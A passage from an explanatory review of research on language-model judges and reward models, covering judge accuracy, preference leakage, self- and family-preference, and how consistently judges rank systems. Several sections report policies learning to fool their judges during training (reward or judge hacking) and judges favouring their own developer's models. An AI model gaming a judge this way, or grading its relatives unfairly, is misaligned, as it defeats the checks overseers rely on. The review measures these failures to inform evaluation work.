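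Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each judge's explanation matched a reference explanation. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists instead of kinder replies. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, as did 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

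| Benchmark | Correlation of verdict accuracy with policy results | Correlation when the reasons must also match |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

These correlations come from a handful of judges, several of which the team trained itself, so they are probably less precise than they look. The training results support the same conclusion, though. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. The same thing could have happened to the reasoning judges in the story experiment. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the judge only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, the policy trained with it averaged 61.7 over eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only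 judge and 53.9 for the starting model.

All of that improvement over the starting model came from three tests with LLM judges, including Arena-Hard-V2, where the score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. On the five tests with answer keys or automatic checks, the policy scored slightly lower than the starting model. Preference training often slightly reduces accuracy in mathematics and programming, so the drop doesn't mean that the gains were false. But a large gain on Arena-Hard isn't strong evidence of improvement unless someone also reads the answers, given the Llama policy's success on the same benchmark.

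### When a test of the judge is informative

Accuracy is a better guide when the judges differ a lot. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems against judges that had to decide, without an answer key, whether a solution was correct. The experiment covered 12 combinations of policy and judge, and it needed no gold judge because the answers are known.

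The judge accepted more answers as training went on in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded its acceptance rate. Accuracy never improved by more than 4 percentage points on average, and in the worst cases it fell sharply. One judge with 1.5 billion parameters went from accepting 68% of a policy's answers to accepting practically all of them, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%. Training the larger policy on the true answers instead raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so a real improvement was possible.

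Wang measured how deeply a policy fooled its judge with

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that would pass the judge's threshold before training, and F is the share that pass it later. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the fraction is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. This means that the policy has learned to get past half of the judge's original defences.

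The judge's initial accuracy predicted this fraction fairly well, with policies generally fooling the more accurate judges less. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Its rank correlation with the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But two judges with AUCs of about 0.70 ended with fooled fractions of 0.80 and 0.98 against the same policy.

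This conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to, because the AUCs of these judges ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, while Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost tied on every benchmark. An accuracy test is useful for ruling out a poor judge but not reliable for choosing between two good ones.

Larger evaluators often have an advantage that tests of preference prediction understate. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one trained clearly better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best Arena-Hard results, while the 7-billion-parameter model tended to reward longer and longer answers. A higher RewardBench score didn't always mean a better policy, and susceptibility to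 reward hacking mattered more. In the story experiment, too, larger verdict-only judges kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy, even when they were bigger than the policy.

Two judges with the same accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for tasks with correct answers. If a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate f and rejects correct ones at a rate m, and the errors are random, then

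average reward for a correct answer − average reward for a wrong one = 1 − f − m

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the difference is 0.7. Correct answers still earn more reward, so the policy learns to answer correctly, but more slowly. In one reviewed study, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions solved 72% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when trained with clean rewards.

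The formula doesn't apply if the policy can learn which answers trigger errors. Such errors can stop progress or ruin the policy even if they are rare at first, because training makes the answers that trigger them more common. Gupta and Joshi also describe a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. An error rate measured before training may therefore be far lower than the rate on the trained policy's answers.

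### Does the reward model need to be related to the policy?

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that which reward model to choose depends on how the developer will use it. They first tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers. A reward model's average score on their benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its picks.

They then used each of 17 reward models to train a policy by PPO, starting from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies. But well-matched reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about as good as a version of Tulu 3 trained by DPO on the same preference data.

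Reward models with a different background did much worse. Some were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and others had learned from prompts unlike those used in the policy's training. Several had top benchmark scores, yet often brought no improvement. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both built on the same Llama base model, so sharing a base model was apparently not enough. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

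Being related to the policy can't be a general requirement, at least for LLM judges. In the Meta and Yale experiment, Qwen3 judges strongly affected a Llama policy, though for the worse. *QUBRIC* got similar results with a Claude judge and two Qwen judges, at least one of which must have been unrelated to the policy. The PPO experiment used a single starting policy and only reward models that shared its tokenizer, so it shows a problem in one setup but not how widely the problem applies.

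The mathematics experiment provides slight evidence in favour of related judges. Its policies were Qwen2.5 models, and the Qwen2.5 judge was the hardest to fool among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The smaller policy's fooled fraction was 0.37 with that judge, 0.67 with a Llama judge and 0.85 with an OLMo judge. But the Qwen2.5 judge was also the most accurate of the three before training, which may fully explain the difference.

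The training judge doesn't need to be related to the final evaluator either. Qwen3 judges learned to predict the scores of the final evaluator, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, closely enough to train policies that it rated highly. None of these experiments varied only whether the judge and evaluator were related, so they don't show whether a related judge would have been easier to train or would have shared more of the evaluator's weaknesses.

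## Do judges favour models trained on their own or their relatives' outputs?

A judge can shape a policy without scoring it during training. Developers often fine-tune a small model on answers that a larger one wrote, because such answers cost little to produce and are usually good. If the larger model or a close relative then grades the small model's answers, it may reward those that share its own style and format. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave that name to the resulting inflation in scores. It differs from *self-preference*, where a judge favours answers it wrote, and from *family preference*, where it favours answers by other models from the same line, as when one GPT model favours another's.

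Judges often grade models trained on their own or their relatives' outputs. Li and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as their judge, all listed models trained on answers from GPT-4 or another GPT model.

### Teachers grading their own students

To measure the effect, the team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, which were less likely to have learned from another model's answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

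Both judges in a pair see the same answers, so if one student is simply better, it should win by a similar margin under either judge. The *preference leakage score* measures how much better the students do with their own teachers. For each student,

relative advantage = (win rate from its own teacher − mean win rate) / mean win rate

where the mean is taken over the two judges. The leakage score is the average of the two students' relative advantages. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60%, and the other judge gives that student 40%. The mean is 50%, so each student's advantage is (60 − 50) / 50, and the score is 20%. For evenly matched students, the score is roughly the number of points by which the two judges' win rates differ.

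On AlpacaEval 2.0, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs won 55.1% of its comparisons with one trained on Gemini's outputs when GPT-4o judged, and 36.8% when Gemini judged, so each judge ranked its own student first. The preference leakage score, which measures how much judges favour models trained on their own outputs, is 18.4% for this pair.

The table gives averages over the two benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team added later.

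| Pair of models | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero means that the two judges largely agreed about the two students, but they may both have been fair or may have shared the same biases. A high score doesn't show which judge is biased, so three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against the annotators' majority vote, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and LLaMA the least, which fits the high scores of the pairs that include Gemini. The exact size of the bias is less certain, because rewording the judges' prompts raised the Arena-Hard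 score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### How close does the relation have to be?

Li and colleagues varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
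| The writer had learned from the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (judges GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (judges GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |

Leakage was almost as strong when it passed through an intermediate model, so a policy can pick up a judge's habits indirectly. Changing to another model in the family reduced leakage much more. However, the older judges in the last row were also weaker, and random errors pull every win rate towards 50%, so some of the drop to 2.8% may be noise in the verdicts.

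Mixing in answers written by humans or other models reduced the score roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students generally had higher scores. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn surface features that recur throughout the data, such as format.

Two tests support that explanation. In the first, the judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the answers did carry a recognisable trace of the teacher. In the second, a Qwen model rewrote the answers to remove particular features while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was removed, 9.8% when format was removed, and 11.2% when the wording was changed. For LLaMA and Gemini,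 the most effective rewrite lowered it only from 18.8% to 14.5%. Surface features seem to explain a good part of the leakage, but not all.

### Copying a judge's answers or learning from its verdicts

A policy trained by reinforcement learning or DPO isn't trained on the judge's own answers. To test this case, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, sampled two answers from it for each prompt, and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them. DPO on those choices gave a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning on the judges' answers. Using four of a judge's answers only as examples in the prompt gave −2.7%.

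Learning from a judge's verdicts therefore gave the model a much smaller advantage with that judge than copying its answers did. The comparison didn't control for how much each method changed the model, which may explain part of the difference. The result is also consistent with Sharma and colleagues' experiment, in which imitation succeeded.

A judge's verdicts can still convey more than its view of quality. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) tested whether a judge's irrelevant preference can pass to a policy through scores alone. Earlier work had found such transfer when a student model trained on a teacher model's text, even when that text was only lists of numbers.

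The policies had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was another copy of the same starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, such as elephants. The reward for each list was the log-probability the judge assigned it. A second run was identical except that its judge preferred tigers. If the first policy ended up favouring elephants more than the second did, the preference must have passed through the scores, because neither policy was ever shown the name of its judge's animal.

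Kim and Choi ran 48 versions of this experiment, two of which failed a validity check. The preference carried over in 17, at a threshold where about one in twenty such findings should be false. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7%, and the animals that policies named when asked hardly changed.

The judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or numbers of a certain size. Making some of the favoured lists more likely happened to require changes to the model that also made the animal's name more likely. When Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' scores from the reward, the effect disappeared.

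They detected no transfer from judges of another model family or with 8 billion parameters. Those judges' scores also reflected the animal, but the judges favoured different lists. This kind of transfer may therefore need a judge built on the same model as the policy, whereas leakage through text passed easily from GPT-4o to Mistral.

When the same method was used with judges that favoured rude or harsh answers, the Qwen policy's descriptions of itself shifted by at most about one percentage point, measured by the choices its probabilities implied. At the end of training, though, two of the twelve versions in this second set had moved against the judge's preference. The reward in these experiments was also unusual because it was a log-probability, which can register tiny differences between two lists. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 would give most such lists the same grade.

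### Are the judge's own answers simply better?

A judge may favour its own answers because they are better. Strong models tend to write good answers and judge well, so an accurate judge that is also a strong writer should often choose its own answers. The leakage experiment showed that two judges disagreed in a consistent direction, but it didn't show which one was right.

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Summaries have no answer key, so this early evidence couldn't settle the question. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

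Most self-preference was justified. In mathematics comparisons where exactly one answer was right, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were correct. But when its own answer was wrong, it still voted for that answer 86% of the time. These figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. For example, suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 comparisons. If it votes for itself in 95 of those and in three of the other four, 95 of its 98 votes for itself are correct, but it misjudges three of the four comparisons in which its answer is wrong. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced such errors.

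Even a wrong vote for itself doesn't prove that a judge likes its own work. A model that got a problem wrong may find any plausible wrong answer convincing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

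On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, about 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 36%, practically the same as it gave other models'. In one set of news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 points *less* likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. Self-preference fell to about 10% of what the original method would have measured, and around half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Larger Qwen models showed the clearest remaining self-preference, but some of those results are based on few questions (50 in the MMLU example). The control might also remove too much, because it would have subtracted family preference as well if some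 of the substitute answers came from the judge's relatives.

The innocent explanation is only partly reassuring for a researcher who grades a policy with its teacher. A policy that has copied the judge's answers has probably also learned some of the judge's mistakes, which are the ones the judge is worst at noticing.

### Family preference with the answers held fixed

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers need another way to separate an answer's quality from a judge's preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four. Each judge's own family was represented by a model of a different size, so no judge compared its own answers.

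Awuni and colleagues tested for family bias by asking whether a family's answers got more support from the related judge than from the other three judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with answer quality. By that comparison, the Qwen judge looked biased by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all, but Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so a fair Qwen judge would also have supported Qwen most.

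| Family that wrote the answers | Support from the related judge | Support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Since every judge saw the same answers, the quality of the answers can't explain the differences. A judge might still be better than outsiders at recognising its relatives' real strengths. To check this, the team used two human annotators' verdicts on 248 of the comparisons. Adjusting for these verdicts left the family effect unchanged, but the check could miss small differences because the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled.

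Judges may favour their relatives' answers partly because the text is more predictable to them. On average, they assigned each word or word fragment in a relative's answer about twice the probability they assigned one in an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because a third factor could make text both predictable and appealing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also reports that answer style and the judge's later training influence self-preference.

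The difference averaged 6.7 points, which matters mainly when comparing models with similar scores. Neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten were typically about one point apart. The 6.7 points may be an underestimate, because more than half of the judges' verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places, and the team counted these as ties, which hides any preference in them.

These were fairly small models from 2024, and results for stronger judges are mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families after a correction for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a large effect for medical answers. Judges ranked their own family's two answers, out of eight, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. One of the two was often the judge's own, so the figure mixes self-preference with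 family preference.

Other recent studies found little family preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of frontier judges grading their own families more leniently. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports small effects on particular personality traits when Gemini and Claude models did the labelling. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge rated GPT-5.4's descriptions lower than a Gemini judge did (0.48 against 0.58). On a second measure, each judge scored its own family 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the four systems in the same order. More specific grading questions may reduce family preference, although no study covered here varied only how specific the questions were.

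### Search rankers and search judges

A search ranker and a relevance judge both estimate how well a document answers a query, so if both are language models, they may make the same mistakes. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) tested this on 97 queries from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, with passages that human assessors had labelled for relevance.

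A keyword search found 100 passages per query, and 13 rankers reordered them. Seven rankers were language models, and the other six, called *oracles*, used the human labels. One oracle sorted the passages by label, and the other five started from that order and swapped some of the best passages with some of the worst. The scores below are for the 2019 queries. They range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results.

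| Ranker | Graded by human labels | Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with the first and last passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5 (a fine-tuned language model) | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Keyword search alone | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Both oracles ranked above both language models under the human labels, but below them under Gemini. Kendall's tau between Gemini and the human labels was 0.08 over all 14 systems, but the published scores give a tau of 0.81 for the seven language models alone. Gemini ordered the language models much as people did, and disagreed mostly about how language models compare with oracles.

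Balog and colleagues read the reversal as a strong bias towards rankers built on language models. But the design exaggerates the reversal, because the same human labels were used to produce the oracles' rankings and to grade them. The perfect oracle therefore couldn't lose under human grading, as in the BM25 example. Some human labels are debatable, and an oracle follows all of them. The experiment still shows that the rankers and judges assessed relevance similarly to each other and differently from the human assessors. Since Google made all of these language models, the experiment can't show whether other developers' models assess relevance the same way.

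The same judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, showed no general bias towards machine-written text. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages for 4,000 query–passage pairs, the judge didn't rate the rewrites as more relevant than the originals. Relevance depends mainly on what a passage contains, so style may have had little opportunity to affect the ratings.

### Weakening the link

Li and colleagues tested several remedies by having GPT-4 judge human-labelled comparisons that involved its own students. They measured bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students' answers minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected them. For example, if it favoured 30% of the students' answers that should have lost and rejected 12% of those that should have won, the bias would be 18 points.

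The bias was 17.8 points without any remedy. Warning the judge against favouritism left it at 18.3, paraphrasing left it at 18.7, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. Applying a single correction to all comparisons raised it to 20.7. Only a correction estimated from similar held-out comparisons helped much, reducing the bias to 7.3. To use it, a researcher would need a suitable set of such comparisons for each kind of task.

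Another option is to use unrelated judges for training and grading. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained systems to rank children's stories by how well they reflect a culture. One judge supplied the training scores, and a judge from a different family did all the final grading. By the second judge's grades, the ranker trained directly on the first judge's scores did substantially worse than a faster ranker trained to imitate it. The first judge might have preferred the directly trained ranker.

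*CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of judges and leaves out any judge from the same company as the model under test. This exclusion made no difference to its results. It also can't catch every link between judge and model, because a model may have learned from another company's answers, including through intermediate models. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone else to check.

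## Do different judges rank the same systems in the same order?

Most people who consult a leaderboard are comparing finished systems from several developers. If none of the systems was trained on scores from the judges that rank them, reward hacking can't explain a difference between two judges' rankings, but the judges may favor different qualities or make different mistakes. AlpacaFarm's ranking of training methods stayed similar when the evaluator changed, but its team retrained each method for each evaluator. Other researchers have kept the systems and their answers fixed and changed only the judge, with results ranging from nearly perfect agreement to almost none.

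### Large sets of systems

In JuStRank, Gera and colleagues at IBM had 48 judge set-ups each score 63 systems' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Eight set-ups were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models used in four formats each. The team then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes on similar prompts.

The best set-up, Qwen2.5-72B with a scale from "very bad" to "very good", reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83. GPT-4o and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters both reached 0.82, and the tenth-best model reached 0.78. Since 63 systems make 1,953 pairs, a tau of 0.83 means the judge and the voters disagreed about how to order about 166 of them (8.5%).

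These figures are best cases, because each model's figure comes from the format and method of combining scores that agreed best with the human ranking. A researcher without a human ranking couldn't make that choice. The best format also depended on the judge. Most language models ranked systems better when they scored one answer at a time, but GPT-4o did better when it compared each answer with a reference.

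Two judges with the same tau against human voters can still disagree with each other. Suppose each disagrees with the voters on 8.5% of pairs. If those are the same pairs for both judges, their rankings are identical. If none of the pairs overlap, the judges disagree with each other on 17% of pairs, and the tau between them is 0.66.

Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with each other directly in *Magis-Bench*. They gave 23 language models 74 questions from Brazilian exams for people who want to become court judges. Some questions require a legal analysis and others a complete civil or criminal judgment. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 then scored every answer from 0 to 10, using the examiners' official rubrics.

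The average tau between two of these judges was 0.913, which means that two judges disagreed, on average, about the order of 11 of the 253 pairs of models. The two judges that agreed least disagreed about 13. The team also reports a Kendall's W of 0.984. This statistic measures agreement among more than two rankings, and it equals 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones.

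All four judges ranked the same two models first and second and had the same top five. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first and was also one of the judges, but the GPT and Claude judges put it first too. Removing any one judge moved no model more than two places. But no humans graded the answers, and Pires and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could all be rewarding formality or length, or missing the same legal errors.

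### Why close systems trade places

The few disagreements in *Magis-Bench* were mostly between models with similar scores. The table shows five of the 23 models.

| Model | GPT-5.1 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.45 | 7.29 | 7.43 | 6.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.97 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 3.83 |
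| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.91 | 4.26 | 4.59 | 3.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.62 | 4.34 | 4.66 | 3.70 |

Every judge ranks Gemini 3 Pro first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second. But the other three models have nearly equal scores, and Gemini 3 Pro, as a judge, ranks them in the opposite order from GPT-5.1 and Claude.

A simple calculation shows how much this affects tau. Suppose a judge's win rate for each system differs from the one people would give by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If people put one system 1 point ahead of another, the judge reverses their order 36% of the time. It does so 4% of the time when the gap is 5 points, and about once in 5,000 times when the gap is 10 points.

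If the same judge ranks nine systems, each one point ahead of the next, it gets about six of the 36 pairs wrong on average, for a tau of 0.66. If each is five points ahead of the next, it gets fewer than one pair wrong on average, for a tau of 0.98. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so a tau measured on one set of systems may not apply to another.

The *Magis-Bench* models had average scores from 1.8 to 7.0, so most pairs were easy to order. People choosing between models usually compare a few good ones, which are harder to order.

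### Nine popular models and 4,000 votes

In 2026, Han and Kim tested such a case in a preregistered study, fixing the hypotheses, the judges' prompt and the analysis code before collecting the verdicts. Their first hypothesis was that judges often disagree with people about single answers but still rank systems much as people do. This is a common reading of work by Gera and colleagues and of *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025). Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the human one.

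The study used 4,000 Chatbot Arena *battles* from 2025, each a pair of answers with one user's vote. The nine models were among those with the most battles and included Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Each of five judges compared every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. If a judge picked different winners the two times, the result counted as a tie.

The table gives Cohen's kappa for single battles alongside tau for the rankings.

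| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

The median tau was 0.67, so the prediction failed. Excluding Luna raises the median to 0.78, but the prediction would still have failed. The majority vote did worse than the two best judges.

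These figures also put bounds on how much the judges disagree with each other. Flash-Lite and Haiku each have two pairs in the wrong order, so they disagree on at most four pairs, and the tau between them is at least 0.78. Luna has 15 pairs in the wrong order, so it disagrees with Haiku on at least 13, and their tau is at most 0.28. Replacing Haiku with Luna would therefore give an almost unrelated ranking of the same answers.

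The kappas are low partly because of the scoring. Han and Kim kept only battles in which the voter chose a winner, so a judge's tie could never match the vote, and the judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of battles.

Surprisingly, the two larger Claude models agreed less with the voters than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. If so, the judge with the lower tau may be better for some purposes.

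### Preferences for particular developers

Han and Kim also measured how much more often each judge favoured a developer's models than the voters did. The figures are in percentage points of win rate, with ties counting as half a win.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
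| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Three of the five judges favoured their own developer's models, but Haiku marked down other Claude models. Luna, an OpenAI model, showed the strongest preference of any judge, and it was for Anthropic's models. Excluding judges from a system's own developer would therefore not have removed the largest distortion in the study.

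This preference probably explains most of Luna's low tau. The voters ranked the three Anthropic models last, and half of the 36 pairs match one of them with another developer's model. A judge that adds 24 points to Anthropic's win rates can reverse many of those pairs. The Opus and Sonnet judges had a similar but smaller effect, moving Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth.

Haiku and Flash-Lite also differed from the voters by more than 10 points for some developers, yet their rankings were close to the human one. Both favoured Google and OpenAI, the developers of the voters' top four models, so their deviations mostly widened existing gaps, which doesn't change the order. This could be a bias that happened to match the voters' taste, or a side effect of consistency. If voters choose a model 60% of the time because their tastes vary, a judge that always applies the same taste may choose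 it 75% of the time. Gera and colleagues call a judge *decisive* if it exaggerates the gap between strong and weak systems in this way.

On a different set of models, with Anthropic's at the top, the same preferences might have given Haiku and Flash-Lite a low tau.

### What a second provider's judge added

A researcher without human votes may repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges, each from a different company, on the 23 pairs of models for which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner. They counted a judge as reaching a conclusion about a pair if its verdicts also showed a significant winner, and counted the conclusion as correct if that winner was the one the voters chose.

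| Source of the conclusion | Correct conclusions | Pairs with a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite alone | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Luna alone | 7 of 14 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |

On average, conclusions from a single judge were correct 80% of the time, and conclusions shared by two judges were correct 90% of the time. The improvement came entirely from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not improve accuracy, because both made the same single mistake. When Luna was one of the two judges, only 8 of the 23 comparisons produced any conclusion.

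Agreement with a second judge therefore helped only when one of the judges was unreliable, and a researcher without human votes wouldn't know whether one was. Frequent disagreement would have been a useful warning that Luna, or at least one of the two judges, didn't match human judgments.

More verdicts from the same judge wouldn't have fixed the problem, because they reduce random error but not a steady preference for one developer. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' winner in 22 of 23 pairs. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet couldn't do so in 6 pairs, Opus in 8 and Luna in 16.

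### How much the human votes can settle

Each battle in Han and Kim's study had only one human vote, so a careless or unusual vote would make every good judge look wrong. In battles where none of the three cheaper judges declared a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The gap may come from a bias the judges share or from odd votes, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

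Random votes matter less in a ranking, but each pair of models had only about 120 votes, which gives each human win rate a standard error of about 4.5 points. In 10 of the 33 pairs that had direct battles, the votes didn't show which model was better. A second group of voters might therefore also have reversed some of the pairs that the judges got "wrong".

The study has other limits. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge, an open model, after registering the study and seeing the Claude judges' results. They say that using it would have required another hosting account. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its performance, although Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well. Ranking only nine systems also gives a coarse measure. When Han and Kim simulated judges that made random mistakes at the observed rates, each real judge's tau fell within the simulated range, so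 the rankings alone couldn't show that the errors were systematic. The evidence for that comes from the developer preferences.

Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, found a similar pattern in more recent battles. According to Arena's summary, its *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026) found that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Han and Kim write that twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 and agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

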